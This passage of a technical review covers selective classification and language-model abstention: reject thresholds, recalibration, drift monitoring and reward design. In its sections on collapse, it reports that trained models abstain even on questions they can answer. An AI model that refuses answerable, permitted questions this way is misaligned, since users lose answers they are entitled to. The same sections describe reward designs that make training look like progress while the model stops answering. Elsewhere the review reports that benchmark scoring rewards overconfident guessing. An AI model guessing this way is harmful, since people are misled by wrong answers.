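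Isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls, was the best recalibration method in the hate-speech tests and one of the simplest. Methods that also used the text gained more, but one of them, which trained boosted decision trees on the model's inputs and scores, took about ten million times as much computing time. Perez-Lebel and colleagues suggest recalibrating separately in different regions of the input space as a compromise that takes less computing time. This gained less, but it can repair the fault in the third row if some region happens to separate the two halves.

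### Thresholds for each class

The error in a score can also depend on which class the classifier has picked. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) shows why Chow's rule is then not optimal, even if every error costs the same. With two classes, a classifier that overstates the probability of one class understates the probability of the other, because the two add up to 1.

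Suppose d is 0.15 and the classifier adds 0.05 to the probability of class A wherever the classes overlap. A case whose true probability of A is 0.82 scores 0.87, so the classifier answers when it should abstain. A case whose true probability of B is 0.88 scores 0.83, so the classifier abstains when it should answer. Raising the common threshold would correct the first mistake but produce more of the second. Setting the threshold at 0.90 for A and 0.80 for B would correct both.

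Fumera and colleagues proved that, for any rejection rate, giving each class its own threshold can make a classifier at least as accurate as using one threshold for all classes. This is a weak guarantee, because the separate thresholds can all be set to the same value. They also compared the two approaches on optical and radar images of farmland near Feltwell, England, classifying 5,820 pixels into five types of land, such as sugar beets and bare soil. With both a nearest-neighbor classifier and a small neural network, separate thresholds gave higher accuracy than a single one at rejection rates up to 20%. But they chose the thresholds on the same pixels they used to measure accuracy. Five thresholds can fit chance patterns better than one, so the real gain was probably smaller.

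### Five reasons for falling short of the oracle

Rabanser and Papernot compare a real classifier with the oracle, which accepts every right answer before any wrong one. They show that the gap between the two is at most the sum of five terms.

| Source of the gap | What they recommend |
|---|---|
| Cases whose inputs do not determine the answer | Repeated labels, to measure how large this part is |
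| A model too simple for the task | A larger or pretrained model |
| Scores in the wrong order | Ensembles, or a separately trained score |
| A small test sample | More labeled cases |
| Imperfect training, or data that have changed | Better optimization, or adapting to the new data |

In the second row of the earlier table of faults, the classifier answers 820 cases and makes 39 errors, while the oracle would make none. If the classifier instead answered the 820 cases with the highest true accuracy, it would make 29 errors. So 10 of the errors come from ranking the cases in the wrong order, and the other 29 come from ambiguous cases or a weak model.

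The sum is an upper limit and can be far above the real gap. In the two-class formula, for instance, the term for a weak model is close to 1 whenever the classifier confidently and correctly predicts "negative". The split is therefore more useful as a checklist than as an exact measure. Rabanser and Papernot also note that a larger model often improves the order of the scores too.

Their experiments varied one cause at a time. Adding noise to an artificial two-class problem widened the gap between the classifier and the oracle, and so did replacing a neural network with logistic regression. On photographs, larger networks came closer to the oracle, and the gap was widest for the images that human annotators disagreed about most. They found the same pattern in a small test with Gemma 3, a language model. On a multiple-choice exam, the area between the model's curve and the oracle's was 0.018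 for the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 for the noisiest.

Temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw class scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities, improved calibration but left the gap almost unchanged. Of the methods compared for correcting confidence, averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, because it changed how the answers ranked by confidence.

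A correction that preserves the order of the scores cannot change the risk-coverage curve, but it can improve decisions by changing where on the curve a given penalty puts the classifier. In the first row of the table of faults, recalibration moves the classifier from 82% coverage to 70% and saves 6 error-units.

Temperature scaling can occasionally change how cases rank by confidence when there are three or more classes. In an example by Rabanser and Papernot, one case has a top probability of 0.576, and the other two classes share the rest equally. Another has a top probability of 0.512 and a second-highest of 0.463. At a temperature of 3, the top probabilities become 0.411 and 0.428, so the second case ranks higher. Such swaps require unusual combinations of scores and rarely matter. Histogram binning can do real damage because it gives all scores in an interval the same value, which creates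 large ties.

An operator can test whether the order could be better by training a second model to predict the classifier's errors from its internal features. If this model predicts errors better than the classifier's own confidence does, the confidence scores omit useful information. Rabanser and Papernot found little room for improvement on CIFAR-10, but a lot on photographs with 100 classes and on a set of 196 car models, except when they used an ensemble.

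### Rejecting only where data are scarce

A classifier trained on few examples may be unsure because the case is ambiguous or because it has seen too little data. Chow's rule adds the two together. Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, propose comparing the penalty only with the second part, the expected loss relative to a predictor that knows the true distribution. For right-or-wrong answers this regret is

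regret = average over plausible models of (highest class probability) − highest class probability after averaging the models

Suppose the training data leave two equally plausible models.

| Probability of class A, model 1 | Model 2 | Average | Total risk | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |

With a penalty of 0.15, Chow's rule rejects all three cases, while Franc and Paplham's rule rejects only the second. In the first case, more data would not help. In the third, the models disagree about the probability but both favor A, so knowing which is correct would not change the answer. Regret is never larger than total risk, so with the same penalty Franc and Paplham's rule never rejects a case that Chow's rule would answer.

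Whether this is sensible depends on who handles the case after an abstention. Suppose a reviewer sees only what the classifier sees and makes the best possible use of it. The reviewer will still err on ambiguous cases, so the classifier should refer a case only if its regret on that case exceeds the price of a review, measured in errors. Franc and Paplham's rule then follows from the earlier calculation for fallible reviewers. But if a doctor can order another test, the first case should go to the doctor, because the classifier's answer would be wrong 40% of the time.

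Franc and Paplham tested the rule only on artificial data, where they fitted cubic curves to noisy points. Over 3,000 trials it had the lowest regret at every size of training set, as expected of a rule designed to minimize regret. With very little data it did about as well as rejecting by total risk. Applying the rule to neural networks would require approximations, such as using an ensemble in place of the full range of plausible models. If every member of the ensemble confidently classifies the letter B as an 8, the estimated regret is close to zero, so the system answers instead of abstaining.

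### When the cases change after deployment

With a fixed threshold, the rejection rate and selective risk change with the mix of cases, but the classifier still makes the right choice to accept or reject each case as long as its scores stay accurate. A change in accuracy at a given score is a worse problem. Suppose a manufacturer redesigns some washing machine parts, and the spare parts classifier is now right on only 80% of the photographs it scores at 0.95. Its scores look normal and it still rejects 18% of cases, but errors rise from 27 to 57 per 1,000 cases and selective risk rises from 3.3% to 7.0%.

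*Available Guardrails* (2026) compares both kinds of change on CLINC, a set of requests to a virtual assistant. When requests outside the assistant's scope rose to 30% of traffic, the precision of an outdated policy fell to 75.3%. Correcting for the exact new proportions restored it to 93.5%, but coverage dropped to 45.5%. When the right answers changed but the requests did not, there was no change in the requests for this kind of correction to use. New labels restored precision to 91.3% after a 5% change, but coverage fell by roughly half. After a 10% change, the recalibrated system rejected everything.

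Abstention can even become counterproductive. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested satellite-image models on increasingly distorted images. The gain from rejecting the least confident 10% of cases shrank to zero, and for the most overconfident models it turned negative, because the models made many of the new errors with high confidence.

A separate filter for unfamiliar inputs can help. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026), which translates written instructions into formal logic, reports that risk rose in all six tests where the difficulty of the instructions differed from that of the calibration data. A filter lowered the risk in five of them, in one case from 12.3% to 7.6%. In the sixth, the filter rejected no inputs beyond those the threshold already rejected.

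### What to monitor

An operator can look for warning signs without labels by tracking the rejection rate, the distribution of scores and how much recent inputs differ from those at launch, both overall and for each important group. None of these would reveal the redesigned washing machine parts if the photographs looked much the same. They can also trigger alarms over harmless changes.

An operator can also reset the threshold without labels. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) compares a fixed threshold with two that are updated monthly to meet a rejection quota. One of these uses a recent window of months, and the other uses all earlier months. A quota keeps the reviewers' workload steady, but the implied penalty can change over time, and the quota cannot show whether the answers have become less accurate.

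The operator needs labels for rejected cases to adjust the threshold, but these labels are often missing. An abstention may leave a case undecided, so nobody learns the right answer. Even if a reviewer decides it, the result is useful only if the system has stored the answer it would have given. Suppose the classifier improves until it is right on 90% of the cases in the 0.80 group. Answering the group's 100 cases would now cost 10 error-units, while rejecting them still costs 15. The company could not discover this from the cases the classifier answers. It also needs to audit a random sample of rejected cases, comparing the stored answers with the truth.

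Answered cases need audits too, because some customers never report a wrong part. These audits may have to be large. In *Available Guardrails*, monitoring with 2,000 probes detected a 2.5% change in the right answers only 11.3% of the time.

If an audit shows that accuracy has fallen, the operator can retrain the classifier. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) points out that the threshold then has to be qualified again, and studies an automatic system that chooses between retraining and resetting only the threshold. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) also requires an update to improve accuracy on the new cases without reducing it on earlier ones.

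### Online risk certificates

Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, turn audits into a running upper limit on the error rate. Their system labels a random sample of n recent cases and adds a safety margin to the error rate it finds:

margin = √( ln(π²n² / 6δ) / 2n )

δ is the accepted chance of failure, which the method divides among all the checks it will ever make. If the limit exceeds a target, the system stops answering, hands cases to people, and schedules either retraining or a return to an older model.

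The guarantee holds for any kind of drift, provided that the sample is uniformly random within the recent window and the choice of cases does not depend on labels nobody has seen yet. Customer complaints would not qualify as such a sample. The labels also have to arrive eventually. Until they do, the certificate applies to an earlier window, so it offers no protection against changes that began after that window.

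The margins are wide. With 1,000 labels and a 5% overall chance of failure, the margin is 9.4 percentage points at the first check and 11.6 at the hundredth. Shrinking it to one point at the first check would take about 140,000 labels. Lamaakal and colleagues also give a version for selective risk, which bounds errors and coverage separately. In the worked example, the operator could audit 1,000 cases and certify only that selective risk is below 17%, when it is really 3.3%. Since the operator already knows the coverage from its own records, it could audit 1,000 answered cases instead. That would lower the limit to about 13%, still far above the 3.5% ceiling considered earlier.

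Lamaakal and colleagues set a much looser limit of 20%. On a stream of tissue images from different hospitals, a classifier with a fixed confidence threshold of 0.6 exceeded this limit at 14 time steps, and their system never did. On a stream that switched between photographs, sketches and other styles of image, the fixed-threshold classifier exceeded it at 27 time steps and their system at one. Their system cost about two and a half times as much to run in both tests. They do not report coverage in the main comparison, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from handing cases to people.

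## Should the penalty be used in training or applied afterwards?

In most examples so far, designers train a classifier first and use the penalty d only to set a threshold on its scores. They can instead include d in the training objective, so that the classifier learns when to abstain while it learns to answer.

Using the penalty in training makes it harder to change later. Suppose a system trained at d = 0.15 has learned the best policy for the 1,000 cases of the worked example. It answers 820 of them, makes 27 errors and gives no scores. The table compares its total loss at other penalties with that of a classifier whose threshold the user can move.

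| New penalty d | Loss with the learned policy | Loss with a new threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 81 | 71 |
| 0.07 | 39.6 | 36 |
| 0.02 | 30.6 | 15 |

A learned policy therefore has to make better decisions at its own penalty to be worth the loss of flexibility.

### Losses that charge for a rejection

The obvious training loss is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one and d for a rejection. Standard training methods cannot minimize it because they adjust a model's parameters in small steps, guided by how the loss changes, and a tiny adjustment usually changes neither the decisions nor the loss. Designers need a substitute loss that varies continuously and still leads to the right decisions at its minimum.

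For two classes, Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri (2016) train two functions together. The sign of h(x) picks the class, and the system answers only if r(x) is positive. With the true class y written as +1 or −1, one of their substitutes is

max( 1 + ½ × (r(x) − y × h(x)), d × (1 − r(x)/(1 − 2d)), 0 )

The first term is large when the system answers incorrectly, and the second is large when it rejects. For a case with error probability e, the lowest expected value of this loss is e × (3 − 2d) if the system answers and d × (3 − 2d) if it rejects. The common factor cancels, so the system should reject when e is above d, as in Chow's rule. The formula requires d to be below 0.5.

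A separate rejection function r(x) helps when the classifier is too simple for its scores to show where it fails. Suppose cases with a measurement above 5 are positive and those below 5 are negative, except that labels below 2 are random. A classifier limited to one cutoff should place it at 5. If its confidence grows with distance from the cutoff, a confidence threshold rejects the predictable cases near 5 and accepts the random ones below 2. A separate r(x) can reject everything below 2 instead. It loses this advantage if the classifier's probabilities are exact.

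Charoenphakdee and colleagues, whose two-class method came up earlier, extend it to many classes by training one yes-or-no classifier per class. Missing the true class costs d, and claiming a wrong class costs 1 − d. If a class has probability p, claiming it pays when

p × d > (1 − p) × (1 − d)

which simplifies to p > 1 − d. The system answers if exactly one classifier says yes and abstains otherwise. At d = 0.15, a false claim costs 5.67 times as much as a missed class, which is the error penalty L. The method works with many standard losses for yes-or-no classification.

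Both losses contain the penalty d, so changing it usually means retraining. When a system with learned rejection performs better, the reason can be a stronger classifier rather than better rejection, as Feng and colleagues found in work cited by *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*.

### Rewards for language models

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a question, a program or another model grades them, and training makes responses with higher rewards more likely. Suppose a correct answer earns +1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention a. Answering has an expected reward of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, so it pays when

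p > (1 + a)/2

With a = 0, a common choice, the threshold is 0.5 regardless of the application. In the worked example, even the least certain cases have a confidence of 0.60, so a system that maximized its expected reward would answer every case. If the true penalty were 0.05, its loss would be 79, compared with 30 for the best policy.

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied the abstention reward, *a*. They trained two small open models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B, on about 8,000 questions and tested them on about 100. The table shows their results on four-option medical questions, with the threshold each reward implies.

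| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Granite abstains | Granite wrong | Qwen abstains | Qwen wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0% | 50.8% | 0% | 39.3% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 7% | 46.4% | 6.5% | 33.3% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 78% | 6% | 16% | 27% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 100% | 0% | 41% | 10.3% |

The first row matches Chow's rule, since a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time. Granite's behavior in the last row looks like a failure of training. Before training, it answered 46.8% of the questions correctly, so it probably had at least a 65% chance of being right on some of them. Because there were so few test questions, many of these percentages are uncertain by up to ten points.

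On open-ended mathematics problems, the same training at a reward of −0.25 produced no abstentions. Granite had said "I don't know" on only 0.03% of problems before training, so there were almost no abstentions to reinforce. Jha and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned the model on data in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". With a reward of −0.5, the model then abstained on 39% of the problems but answered only 35% correctly, down from about 46% before any training.

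*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adapts the reward for abstaining to each question. It samples eight responses and calculates p̂, the share of attempted answers that are right. The reward for abstaining is 1 − 2p̂, which is +1 on a question the model always gets wrong and −1 on one it always gets right. Answering has an expected reward of 2p̂ − 1, so abstaining is again the better choice when p̂ < 0.5. The adaptive reward strengthens the incentive to abstain below this threshold and to answer above it, but leaves the threshold unchanged.

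Putting this value directly into the reward lowered accuracy by 0.76 percentage points, because it weakened the signal from rare correct answers to hard questions. Pan and colleagues therefore add it after the algorithm has compared the responses. In a single training run, this version beat the fixed reward on only 17 of 31 datasets. The score used for this comparison combines how many of the model's abstentions were warranted with how many of the warranted abstentions it made.

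### Collapse into always abstaining

A high error penalty can teach a model to abstain even on questions it can answer. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can happen when answering everything earns less than always abstaining, which is the case when d is below the model's error rate (0.079 in the worked example). At d = 0.05, the error penalty L is 19, and answering all 1,000 cases scores 921 − 19 × 79 = −580 points. Training then lowers the model's general tendency to answer. If easy and hard questions share that tendency, the model stops answering the easy ones too.

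Once a model almost never answers, further training has difficulty reversing this. If P is the probability of answering, the training signal from the reward is proportional to P × (1 − P), which vanishes as P approaches zero. Developers usually add a term that pulls the model back toward its original behavior, but that pull contains the same factor and also vanishes. The average reward rises toward zero as the model stops answering, so the training curve looks like progress.

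Che and colleagues showed this with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on factual questions. On 500 questions it could answer well, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time. The median stayed at 1.000 in a control run that removed the reward signal from the hard questions. A 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed but recovered after more than 6,000 steps.

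Jha and colleagues' results fit this account. Granite's abstention rate jumped from 7% to 78% when the implied threshold rose above its original accuracy of 46.8%. Qwen's original accuracy was 67.5%, above all four thresholds, and its abstention rate rose more gradually.

The training algorithm can also cancel the effect of the penalty's size. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, subtracts the average reward of a group of responses from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If only one of G responses is an answer and the rest are abstentions that earn 0, the answer's normalized reward is √(G − 1) if it is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong, whatever the value of L. The effective confidence threshold for answering is then 0.5, even if the designer chose L = 9 to set it at 0.90.

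### Training the confidence instead

A compromise is to train the model to state an accurate confidence and set the threshold later. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) adopted this approach in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* after they trained one model with a random threshold in each prompt and found that its abstention rate barely changed with the threshold.

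In their revised method, the model gives an answer and a confidence c. For any threshold t, a correct answer would earn +1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 2t − 1, and the system would answer if c is at least t. Averaging this reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

2c − c² for a correct answer, −c² for a wrong one

If a model states confidence c and its true chance of being right is p, its expected reward is 2cp − c². This is highest at c = p, so the model does best by stating its real chance of being right, and a user can then apply any penalty.

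Wu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model this way on mathematics problems. On 100 very hard problems, the model gave a correct answer higher confidence than a wrong one 90% of the time, compared with 79% after ordinary training, and its accuracy did not fall. The skill carried over only partly to a test of obscure facts, where the model got 5.8% of the questions right. Its calibration error on that test fell from 0.82 to 0.46, which is still far too large for setting a threshold without recalibration.

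Che and colleagues recommend a similar design as the remedy for collapse, since a model that must always answer cannot end up abstaining on everything. They add that correctness has to count for more than accurate confidence. If only the confidence counted, a wrong answer with a confidence of zero would get the maximum score. The formula above weights the two equally, so at a stated confidence of zero the model gains nothing by being right more often.

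### Better answers or better abstention?

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* argues for separating training from the decision to abstain. Its method, TAPS, trains a model only to answer correctly, then applies a threshold to a separate confidence score. One such score comes from a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal state whether an answer is right.

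The researchers compared TAPS with three methods of training abstention on three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. R-Tuning fine-tunes a model to express certainty or uncertainty. TruthRL uses the rewards +1, −1 and 0, and UCPO calculates the value of abstaining during training. The table gives the average selective risk when every method answers the same share of questions as the abstention-trained model.

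| Abstention training | Its risk | Starting model with a probe | TAPS with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

To find out why TruthRL beat a threshold on the starting model, the researchers split the change in errors into two parts:

remaining errors = original errors − net answers corrected − wrong answers withheld

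In the worked example at 82% coverage, this is 79 − 0 − 52 = 27. The middle term is 0 because a threshold cannot correct an answer. Of the questions TruthRL rejected, the starting model would have got 84.3% wrong. A good external score, based on how much ten sampled answers differ in meaning, did about as well at 84.6%. TruthRL's advantage came from more accurate answers, which ordinary accuracy training can also provide.

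Accuracy training often made the model's own confidence signals less informative, especially for Llama. Fitting a new probe after training largely avoided this problem. TAPS had lower risk than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons across three versions of TruthRL with different abstention rewards. But nearly all of the average gain came from Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons at length before answering.

TruthRL also gave poor control over coverage. Abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 imply thresholds of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, yet coverage differed by less than five percentage points in eight of nine settings. In another test, raising the reward from −1 to −0.9 should have moved the threshold only from 0 to 0.05, but coverage dropped abruptly.

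### One model for each penalty

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) are more favorable to training with the penalty in *Honesty over Accuracy*. They trained a separate model for each value of L, using the exam scoring from earlier as the reward. They compared these models on hard competition mathematics with one trained to state its confidence, which abstained when its confidence was below the threshold for each L. They scored the models by the number of correct answers minus L times the number of wrong ones, per 100 problems.

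| L | Confidence model: correct / wrong | Trained for this L: correct / wrong | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.3 / 7.4 | 87.6 / 6.3 | +1.5 |
| 2 | 80.9 / 5.8 | 85.8 / 6.1 | +4.4 |
| 5 | 80.9 / 5.8 | 81.8 / 5.2 | +4.0 |
| 10 | 42.7 / 2.6 | 62.9 / 2.8 | +18.6 |

Part of the large gap at L = 10 comes from the choice of threshold. The confidence model behaved almost identically at thresholds of 0.67 and 0.83, so few of its scores lay between them, but it lost nearly half of its correct answers when the threshold rose to 0.91. If the threshold had stayed at 0.83 for L = 10, the model would have scored about 23 (80.9 − 58) instead of 17, and the gap would have shrunk by a third, to about 12 points. The remaining gap suggests that the model's confidence separated right from wrong answers poorly at the top of the scale.

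The conflict with TAPS is smaller than it appears. TAPS used TruthRL rewards that correspond to values of L between 1/3 and 3, so it did not test the high penalties at which Mohamadi and colleagues found their largest gain. It also used probes and repeated sampling rather than the model's stated confidence. Mohamadi and colleagues used a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, which may be one reason their penalties had more distinct effects.

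Their method can still produce a model that almost always abstains. On logic puzzles, the model trained at L = 20 always abstained. At L = 10, abstention on the easy puzzles rose to 97% and later fell back to 10%. On medical questions, the model trained at L = 10 abstained 99.6% of the time. That may be close to the right policy, because at L = 10 a model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident, and none of the medical models was that accurate even on the few questions it answered.

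### Policy learning against a learned selector

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches on Qwen3-14B in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*. They trained four variants of the model with reinforcement learning. They also trained a separate selector on 8,000 question–answer pairs to judge whether the original model's answers were right, then calibrated it on other questions. The table averages results at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, with savings measured in errors.

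| Method | Coverage, TriviaQA | Selective risk, TriviaQA | Saving over always abstaining, per 1,000 TriviaQA questions | Same, NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model's calibrated confidence | 20.2% | 23.0% | 24.2 | −30.8 |
| Best reinforcement-learning variant | 27.6% | 22.1% | 9.1 | −22.5 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 42.5 | −12.0 |

The selector answered more TriviaQA questions with fewer errors per answer, and it did better than the original confidence in all three training runs. On NQ-Open, a second set of factual questions, always abstaining would have been better than any of these methods. Terven and colleagues calibrated the selector only on TriviaQA, so its probabilities may have been poorly calibrated for NQ-Open.

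This is weak evidence against reinforcement learning, because each of those runs used 504 questions, while the selector had 2,000, and differences between the variants changed direction from one run to the next. Terven and colleagues also point out that the model can learn from the penalty only when some of the sampled responses to a question are abstentions. If all of them are answers, the penalty lowers their rewards equally and cancels out when the algorithm subtracts the average.

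### When the penalty may change

A good external score is the safer default if the penalty is likely to change, because the user only has to move a threshold. Training another model takes much longer. Mohamadi and colleagues needed 21.5 to 33 GPU-hours for each medical model, which had only 1.7 billion parameters. They also trained one model on a mixture of penalties stated in the prompt, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separate models.

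An adjustable threshold helps little if the score it is applied to is poor. Mohamadi and colleagues evaluated each mathematics model at penalties it was not trained for. The last column gives each model's largest regret over L from 1 to 10, relative to the best of the five models.

| Trained at L | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 5 | Score at L = 10 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.1 | 34.4 | −20.2 | 59.4 |
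| 1 | 81.8 | 55.8 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
| 2 | 80.9 | 57.1 | 27.3 | 11.9 |
| 5 | 78.5 | 56.1 | 28.2 | 11.0 |
| 10 | 61.5 | 51.6 | 39.2 | 20.3 |

An organization that knows only that L is between 1 and 10 would minimize its largest regret by using the model trained at L = 5. At L = 10, this model scores over 11 points higher than the confidence model with its threshold set for that penalty. If the organization knows how likely each value of L is, it can train at the average L.

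Training a model with the penalty is worth trying if the penalty is high and stable and a program can check the answers. None of these studies compares such a model with a well-tuned probe at L = 10, so an organization would have to test both on its own questions. The models trained in these studies all had 14 billion parameters or fewer, and larger ones may behave differently.

The organization can also combine the two designs if the penalty for errors is more likely to rise than to fall. The TAPS paper tests a model trained with TruthRL plus a probe that withholds more of its answers. On two of three question sets, this combination sometimes had a lower risk than TAPS when it answered few questions. But a probe cannot recover an answer that the model never gave, so the organization should train for the lowest error penalty it expects and raise the threshold later.

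## Do language models act on a stated penalty?

Instead of training a separate model for every penalty, a developer can write the penalty in the prompt, so that a bank and a quiz app, for example, could use the same model. The prompt might say that a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 3, and the model then decides which questions to answer. Studies from 2026 suggest that this works poorly. Changing the wording of the prompt often made the tested models abstain far more or far less, but changing the penalty usually had only a small effect.

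### Why tests should state how they score errors

Most tests of language models count correct answers and treat "I don't know" as wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that such tests encourage guessing. On such a test, a model that answered all 1,000 cases in the worked example would score 921. If it abstained on the 180 cases it was least sure of, it would make 52 fewer errors but score only 793. With a penalty of 9 points per error, the same abstentions would raise its score from 210 to 550.

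Kalai, Nachum and colleagues prove in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Nature, April 2026) that abstaining is never the best reply when only correct answers earn credit. Whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, at least one answer has some chance of being right, while an abstention earns nothing. Of the ten evaluations they examined from popular leaderboards, only WildBench gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave very little.

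This can distort comparisons between models. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini is more accurate, but it is the better choice only if d is above about 0.92, meaning an abstention is almost as bad as an error. When the prompt told both models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. The original difference in accuracy came from GPT-5-mini abstaining more often.

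Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule alongside each question, which they call an open rubric. One version gives 1 point for a correct answer, t points for an abstention and 0 for an error, so answering has the higher expected score when the chance of being right is above t. The exam scoring described earlier is equivalent when the error penalty is L = t/(1 − t).

At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3, as in the Nature article, but the 2025 preprint gives 2, as Moon (2026) points out in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of 0.67, so an instruction that combines it with "more than 75% confident" contains two different rules.

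Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a threshold when they ask a chatbot a question. A test with an open rubric therefore measures whether a model can follow a stated rule, and a model that passes may still use a threshold that doesn't suit the stakes when the prompt doesn't mention them.

### Four commercial models on SimpleQA

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues gave all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They stated thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 in the prompts, which correspond to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. They also tried a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and then judges whether its answers agree, and the system abstains if they do not.

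The table shows the average score per question.

| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Same, with safeguard | Score at L = 1, rule not stated | Score at L = 1, rule stated | Rule stated, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

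The safeguard lowered accuracy for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would remove it. When the prompt stated the rule, the safeguard improved the score at every penalty, even at 0, where the system used the second answer to pick the better of the two instead of abstaining.

On its own, stating the penalty raised every model's score at L = 1, by 0.03 for Gemini and 0.20 for Grok. Models also abstained more as the threshold rose, with one exception.

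But they did not abstain enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right at L = 3, and fewer than 90% at L = 9. Kalai and colleagues attribute the low scores to overconfidence. This is plausible because the models did respond to the threshold, but a model that estimated its chances accurately and applied too low a threshold would get the same scores.

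### Penalties of up to 100

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, January 2026) tested ten models with a method called RiskEval and found almost no response to the penalty. The prompt gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention, and a penalty of up to 100 points for an error. The models also had to state their confidence as a number. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a very hard test across many subjects; GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions; and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

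At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is 99% sure. The models kept answering nearly everything, even on HLE, where most of them were usually wrong. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to abstain made almost no difference.

Stated confidence hardly changed with the penalty either. This is appropriate, because the penalty does not affect whether an answer is right. Wang and colleagues could therefore apply the threshold L/(1 + L) to the stated confidence themselves. To compare results across penalties, they divided each score by 1 + L, which gives the saving over always abstaining in errors per question. The table shows the saving per 1,000 questions, averaged over penalties of 10 or more.

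| Model | Test | Model decides | Threshold on stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | HLE | −537 | −87 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | HLE | −517 | −169 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPQA Diamond | −181 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | GPQA Diamond | −63 | 7 |

On HLE the external threshold removed most of the loss, but both models still did worse than a system that never answers. Their stated confidence was much too high, and Wang and colleagues did not recalibrate it. Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence averaged 89% on HLE, with an average calibration error of about 50 percentage points. The threshold can also do slight harm if a model is underconfident. GPT-5-nano answered nearly all the school mathematics problems correctly, but its stated confidence averaged only 81%, so the threshold withheld correct answers.

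Some of the study's other measures are less informative because they treat the stated confidence as the true chance of being right. One is the regret of each decision, which is low for a model that always states near-certainty, even if it is usually wrong. On HLE at high penalties, GPT-4.1-mini had the second-lowest regret of the ten models and the second-worst actual score.

The HLE and GSM8K tests used 128 questions per penalty, which may have been too few to detect changes of a few percentage points. The rule requires a much larger change on HLE, where the best policy at a penalty of 100 is to abstain on nearly every question, and 128 questions would almost certainly have been enough to detect it.

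### Rewarding abstention instead of penalizing errors

In RiskEval, an abstention always earned 0 points. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, April 2026) also varied that reward. GPT-5 mini answered 14,267 questions from PopQA, a set with many obscure facts. A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, and the model was also prompted to state its confidence.

| Stated reward for "I don't know" | Implied threshold | Coverage | Selective risk |
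|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 84.8% | 48.6% |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 68.8% | 41.6% |
| 0.4 | 0.70 | 68.9% | 41.8% |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 68.2% | 41.8% |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 64.8% | 40.0% |

Mentioning a reward of 0.2 for abstaining cut coverage by 16 percentage points, and quadrupling the reward to 0.8 cut it by only four more. At an implied threshold of 0.90, selective risk should be at most 10%, but it was 40%.

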